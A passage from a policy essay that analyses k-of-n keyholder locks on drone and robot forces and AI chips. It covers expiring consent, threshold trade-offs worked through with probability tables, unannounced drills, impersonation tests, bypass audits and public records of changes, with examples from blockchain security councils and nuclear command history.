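If consent expires automatically, stopping the force does not require winning a vote. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose automatic expiry for AI chips that would run only under rules approved by several states. Each set of rules would last for a limited time, such as three months. All the approving states would have to sign new rules, but a majority could extend the old ones, so that a single state could not shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

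Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips. By refusing to renew the rules, it could disable its rivals' chips and keep using its own. An army with unlocked weapons could do the same to a drone fleet controlled by a quorum. If its generals held enough keys to prevent renewal, they could let the fleet's authority expire, which would leave the army as the strongest force in the country.

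Frequent renewals limit how long a captured force can operate, but they create more chances for a renewal to fail. With p = 0.9 and only one attempt at each renewal, keyholders of a 5-of-9 lock would miss at least one renewal in about 1% of years if they renewed monthly and 28% if they renewed daily. If they started early enough to allow a second, independent attempt, the figure for daily renewals would fall to 0.03%. In a war, the same jamming might block both attempts, so the second should use a different means of communication.

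A force can remain partly usable after its rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip whose rules have expired could return to a permanent, more restrictive set. Similarly, drones could return to base while interceptors kept working. This reduces the harm from a missed renewal, but a plotter could do whatever the permanent rules allow without anyone's consent.

Expiry also helps when drones are out of contact. If keyholders withdraw consent and the drones don't receive the message, an onboard clock would still end the mission. The clock has to resist tampering, because an attacker who can set it back can extend the mission.

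The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution is an expiring authorization that depends on the president to observe it. The deadline for the Iran war was May 1, 2026. PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that President Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated", but made clear that the war might be far from over. Fighting resumed on July 7. Trump's formal notice to Congress opened a new 60-day period, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

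A lock could prevent this by counting all the days the force was active within a year, so that a pause would not reset the count. It could also require more consents at each renewal, such as five of nine for the first month, six for the second and seven for the third. A leader would then need wider support to extend an emergency than to declare one. But with p = 0.9, a vote requiring seven consents would fail 5.3% of the time, and an invader could try to prolong the war until the defenders lost their authority to fight. Rising thresholds therefore suit domestic emergencies better than wars of defence.

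### Using force first and reviewing it afterwards

A government may want to let one or two people act immediately and have others review the decision later. This avoids nearly all the delay, but it relies on the reviewers to catch almost every misuse. If any two of nine keyholders can release the force, a plotter with a 10% chance of capturing each has a 22.5% chance of capturing at least two. To be as safe as a 5-of-9 lock, the review would have to stop 99.6% of those captures before they led to serious harm.

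A review can easily come too late. By Just Security's count, the United States had carried out 15 boat strikes and killed 65 people by the day before the 60-day limit on the strikes. Coup plotters could arrest the reviewers in the first hour.

The force should therefore shut down unless the reviewers approve its continued use. If it keeps running until they object, a plotter only has to silence them. The emergency rule should also limit the number of drones, the area and the time. It might let two keyholders send a tenth of the fleet to the border for an hour, but require five consents to continue. It should not let the two send even a few armed drones to the capital, where an hour could be long enough to kill the head of government and most of the keyholders.

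## A worked choice and the tests it should pass

Imagine a small republic with a hostile neighbour. It has replaced the soldiers in one army brigade with armed ground vehicles and drones, which stay locked until enough of nine keyholders consent. The president, the legislature and the highest court each appoint three keyholders, who have an hour to answer a request. The border is two hours' drive from the capital, so machines released to meet an invasion could surround parliament within hours. The republic therefore wants one threshold for everything the brigade does except air defence, which the keyholders approve in advance. It is choosing between five, six and seven keyholders.

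| Situation | 5-of-9 | 6-of-9 | 7-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking in calm conditions (p = 0.9) | 0.09% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Blocking under attack (p = 0.6) | 27% | 52% | 77% |
| Capture by a plotter who already has three keyholders | 11% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Blocking when those three refuse in a real emergency | 11% | 47% | 100% |

The capture figures are for a case in which the president wants to seize power, his three appointees will help him, and each of the other six has a 10% chance of being captured (c = 0.1). In the bottom row, the same three refuse to release the brigade against a real invasion, perhaps because the invader has promised to keep the president in office, and each of the other six has a 90% chance of consenting.

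A threshold of five is best against every kind of blocking, seven is best against capture, and six is second best in every row. Seven also lets the president's appointees keep the brigade locked without anyone else's support.

### Better keyholders or a different threshold

Raising k from five to seven cuts the president's chance of capturing the brigade from 11% to 0.13%, but it nearly triples the chance that the brigade is blocked during an attack. Changing the keyholders' circumstances can reduce both errors. Better radios and a duty roster might raise p under attack from 0.6 to 0.8. The president could also keep one appointment and give the other two to bodies he does not control, such as the central bank and the bar association.

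| Situation after the changes | 5-of-9 | 6-of-9 | 7-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking under attack (p = 0.8) | 2.0% | 8.6% | 26% |
| Capture if the plotter's bloc shrinks to two | 2.6% | 0.27% | 0.02% |
| Capture if no bloc remains | 0.09% | 0.006% | 0.0003% |

Removing even one person from the bloc cuts the chance of capturing a 5-of-9 lock by more than three quarters, without making a valid order harder to approve.

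The republic still has to choose how many keyholders must agree. Suppose its loss ratio (β) is 4 and half of its emergencies begin with an attack on the keyholders or their communications. After changing the appointments, it cannot be sure that the bloc is gone, so it allows for a 20% chance that a plotter still controls three keyholders. The table gives the expected loss per emergency, where 1 is the loss from one blocked defence.

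| Changes made | 5-of-9 | 6-of-9 | 7-of-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Raise p under attack to 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Probably break up the bloc | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

With no changes, the best choice of k reduces the loss from 0.59 to 0.33. Making both changes then reduces it to 0.06.

It would be reasonable for the republic to make both changes and choose six. That threshold also prevents one or two keyholders from making contradictory orders valid by signing both. But several plausible assumptions would reverse the choice:

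- If p under attack turns out to be below roughly 0.7, five is better.
- Five is also better if the chance of a hidden bloc is less than about one in twelve.
- If β is below 1.8, the republic should choose five, and if β is above about 37, it should choose seven.
- If the hidden bloc would refuse in real emergencies as well as help with a seizure, five is slightly better (0.15 against 0.17), because a 6-of-9 lock would then need all six of the other keyholders.

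Some people who design quorums for digital money would object that six is too low. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a standard for rating blockchain networks, requires a security council of at least eight members with a 75% threshold, which would mean seven of nine. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, analysed such councils with the same binomial method in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025). If each member has an independent 10% chance of failing, as he assumes, a 6-of-8 council cannot act 3.8% of the time, and failing members can force a wrong answer only 0.002% of the time.

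Some object that six of eight people might not sign quickly enough to fix a critical bug. Buterin's answer is to let any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others assemble. The republic cannot delay an invader, so the case for a 75% threshold is weaker for its brigade.

### Unannounced drills

About once a month, at a random hour, an outside examiner should send all nine keyholders a request and record who consents and how long each takes. The request should include evidence to read, because deciding takes time too. In April 2026 a thief moved about $71 million of stolen digital money onto Arbitrum, a blockchain network where nine of 12 council members can order emergency changes. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* reports that the council froze the money about three days after the theft, following what one member called "countless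 hours of debates". Some of the delay came from engineers preparing the software for the freeze, but a drill that only asked members to press a button would have missed both that work and the debate.

Keyholders should use their real keys in a drill. Around 2000, the codes that a US president needs to order a nuclear strike were missing for months, according to Hugh Shelton, then the country's top military officer, in *Did President Clinton or One of His Aides Lose the Nuclear Codes?* An official went to the White House every 30 days to check the codes, but an aide kept saying that the president had them and was in a meeting. The Pentagon discovered the loss only when it went to replace them. Officials who check the codes must now wait until they see them.

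A keyholder can also drop out without the others knowing. When US defense secretary Lloyd Austin was in hospital in January 2024, his chief of staff knew by January 2 but did not tell the White House. A Pentagon spokesman said this was because she had the flu. Fortune (2024) reports that Austin's deputy, who had taken over some of his authority, did not learn why until January 4.

White House staff found similar problems when they began rehearsing for a surprise nuclear attack in 1977. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Memorandum From Crisis Management Staff to the President's Assistant* (1977) called the inherited emergency procedures "neglected, rusty, and out of date". The National Security Archive quotes the staff as saying that an evacuation drill that July went "with precision and speed". But Gulley (1977), a White House official, recorded that the helicopters took 7 minutes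 and 50 seconds to reach the lawn, and that the president's command aircraft took off after 19 minutes. A missile from a nearby submarine could have arrived at about the same time as the helicopters. A reviewer should therefore compare drill times with how soon an attack could arrive, not with the previous drill.

The next year, a memo to President Jimmy Carter, published in Foreign Relations of the United States, said that the secretary of defense would check whether Carter was available before making any more test calls. That check would make the calls useless for measuring p.

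With p = 0.9 and a threshold of six, a drill should fail about once in 120 attempts. If drills are monthly, two failures in the same year would happen by chance only about once in 230 years. Two such failures would therefore suggest that p is lower than the republic assumed or that absences are connected. The examiner should also look for keyholders who are often absent together, since they may share a phone network or an employer.

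A perfect score can also be a bad result. Nine keyholders with p = 0.9 would miss about 11 of the 108 requests they received in a year, and the chance of missing none is about one in 87,000. If they miss none, either they are much better than expected or somebody is warning them before requests arrive.

Something like this happened at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. In June 2003 its guards defeated mock attackers in all four parts of a test, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two guards had watched the simulations the day before. Several guards said that in earlier tests managers had substituted better-prepared people and kept extra armed staff on stand-by, though the inspectors found no documents to confirm this. In 2012, weeks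 after a real security breach at the same plant, the guards received the answers to a knowledge test in advance, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*.

The company that supplied the guards in 2003 had helped plan the tests. The republic's examiner should not answer to the defence ministry, and nobody should be able to change the duty roster after the examiner has chosen the time of a test.

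Unannounced drills can themselves cause false alerts. On January 13, 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the public of a missile. The drill message had wrongly included the words "This is not a drill" (MPR News, 2018). The worker's agency did not require a second officer to confirm an alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. It had also run six missile drills in the preceding eight days, and KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reports that investigators thought such frequent drills, without proper safeguards, had made a false alert more likely.

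In the republic, a drill request should carry a code that makes the brigade's machines reject it, however many keyholders consent. Keyholders should learn it was a drill as soon as they have answered. Some drills should request something they ought to refuse, such as an armed patrol around parliament on thin evidence. Otherwise the drills will train them to consent quickly to anything. If most of them approve the patrol, that is a worse result than a slow response to an invasion.

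### Peacetime scores and wartime performance

Even honest drills can make a lock look more reliable than it would be in a war. US Strategic Command requires the armed services to measure how often crews receive a valid launch order and carry it out, but leaves this figure out when it calculates the chance that a weapon will reach its target. In the Nautilus Institute's analysis of the command's testing instruction, Peter Hayes describes a hypothetical missile that works 90% of the time, with a crew that receives and acts on an order 85% of the time. Together they succeed 76.5% of the time.

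The republic could make the same mistake. A 6-of-9 lock opens in 99.2% of calm emergencies, but the order must still reach the machines, and the machines must start. If the order gets through 95% of the time and the machines start 90% of the time, the brigade responds to only 85% of valid orders. Some drills should therefore run from the first warning until the machines leave their garage, with weapons disabled.

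Multiplying the figures still gives too optimistic a result if one attack can damage the keyholders, the communications and the machines together. Strategic Command excludes enemy action from its definition of weapon reliability. It includes a separate factor for getting past enemy defences in its calculation, but assumes a valid order has already reached the crew. It also grades the radio link between its airborne command post and the missile silos using a year of exercises, and treats 99% connectivity as satisfactory and less than 96% as unacceptable.

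Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, argued in 1987 that no single percentage could describe such a link during a nuclear war. Connections would come and go as relay stations were hit, batteries failed and aircraft moved out of range. People would also improvise, but peacetime tests can't let them do so freely without weakening the controls that prevent unauthorized use. Hayes thinks reliability figures that ignore these problems could make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. The command's actual results are secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the overstatement is.

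The republic's examiner can make some drills harsher by switching off the mobile network, declaring three randomly chosen keyholders dead, and sending the others conflicting reports. The result is probably still an upper limit on p in a war, because an enemy can do things the examiner cannot. A score of 0.9 on quiet days and 0.65 in these drills would mean that the republic should improve its communications or lower the threshold to five.

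### Attempts to recruit or impersonate keyholders

An independent team should also try to obtain consents dishonestly. It could imitate the defence minister's voice, ask a help desk for a replacement device, or offer a keyholder money. Some attempts should take months, because a single fake email shows little about how keyholders would treat people they have known that long. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how the thieves who robbed Drift posed as a trading firm for half a year, starting in autumn 2025. They met Drift's staff at conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited over $1 million of their own money before they deceived the two council members.

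The team should get a court's permission and leave a sealed description of each attempt with the court beforehand. That would prevent a real plotter who is caught from claiming it was a test.

The result is bad if any keyholder consents to a false request, or refuses a bribe but tells nobody. Suppose the president already has three keyholders on his side and approaches three more to reach the six he needs. If each of those three has a 50% chance of reporting him, there is a 12.5% chance that all of them stay silent. If each has a 90% chance of reporting him, that falls to 0.1%.

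These tests cannot measure c the way drills can measure p. If the team tests each keyholder four times a year and nobody gives in, the republic has 36 clean results after a year. Those results would still be consistent with an 8% chance of giving in on each attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance was below 1% would take 299 clean results in a row, or more than eight years of testing.

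Even then, the republic would know only how its keyholders respond to testers. The team cannot kidnap a keyholder's child or offer a post in a government that will hold power for decades. A keyholder who already works for a plotter can pass every test by consenting promptly to valid orders and reporting every bribe. Drills can measure p because loyal keyholders have no reason to hide how quickly they answer, but a captured keyholder has good reason to hide being captured.

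The share of keyholders who fall for a test is therefore best treated as a minimum for c. The reviewer also has to look for arrangements that could raise c, starting with who has power over each keyholder.

### Who appoints, pays and can dismiss each keyholder

The reviewer should write down who appoints each keyholder, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and who provides their guards, telephone and device. Under 6-of-9, anyone with power over four keyholders may be able to block the brigade, and anyone with power over six may be able to capture it. In the republic, the president appoints three keyholders, and his finance minister might set the salaries of the three appointed by the court. The president would then have some influence over six keyholders, though he appointed only three.

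L2BEAT's standard treats all the keys of one organization as a single key and requires a council to disclose its members' names or pseudonyms. It also counts the fewest organizations that could reach the threshold together. According to Base, a network run by Coinbase, enough council members to block a decision must come from outside the main operator. By these measures, the republic's three appointing institutions do fairly well. Any two can release the brigade if their appointees act together, but none can release or block it alone.

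The reviewer should make a separate map for decisions in which keyholders must act to prevent harm. L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes a possible attack on a network whose council needed ten of its 13 members to reverse a false record. An operator could file such a record, bribe four members to do nothing for a week, and then take the money. Raising the threshold to 13 would have made the attack easier, because one bribe would have been enough. If the republic's keyholders must vote to recall the brigade, a plotter could pay a few of them not to vote.

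### Bypasses, standing permissions and spare keys

The engineers who maintain the brigade should list every way to move it without the quorum, including software updates, repair modes, emergency rules, temporary permissions and spare keys. Each entry needs an owner, an expiry date and the number of people who could use it. The reviewer can then pay outside engineers to look for a route missing from the list. Finding one is a bad result, even if it would be hard to use, because it shows that the people in charge do not know their own system.

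Some bypasses are part of the official rules. Arbitrum's council once had a second route that let seven of its 12 members change the network after a delay. The first route, which needed nine members, was meant to stop any malicious change during that delay, but if seven of the 12 supported the change, only five remained to oppose it. The real threshold was therefore seven, as a proposal on the voting site Tally pointed out. The republic would have the same weakness if five keyholders could approve a "maintenance" update that took effect after a week unless six objected.

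The list should include settings as well as people. Travers Smith describes a theft of about $292 million in April 2026 from Kelp DAO, a service that moved tokens between blockchains. Its messaging system could be set to require several independent verifiers, but Kelp required only one, so the attackers needed just one false confirmation. A brigade that accepts reports of an invasion from a single radar station has a similar problem.

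A permission with no expiry date is a bad result, as is a spare key nobody has physically seen in the past month.

### A public record of changes

The republic should publish every change to k or n before it takes effect, with the reason, the date and the names of those who approved it. The record should also cover waiting periods, substitutes and keyholders. According to the security company Range, when Drift replaced a council member five days before the theft, it also removed the waiting period before the council's decisions took effect. A record of only the threshold and the number of members would not have shown that removal.

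The record should also include emergency actions. After the council froze the stolen money, people replying to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) asked when the council could use this power again and what would prevent abuse. One asked for a full timeline to show whether the council needed a lower threshold or better monitoring.

Publishing k lets an enemy work out how many keyholders it must disable. The republic can keep their locations and communication links secret, but its citizens need to know if the government has made the brigade easier to seize. Bad results include a change that took effect before anyone outside the government could object, a "temporary" reduction with no end date, and a threshold in the machines' software that differs from the published one. The reviewer should also repeat the calculations whenever a keyholder is replaced, because one new appointment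 can create a bloc even if k and n stay the same.
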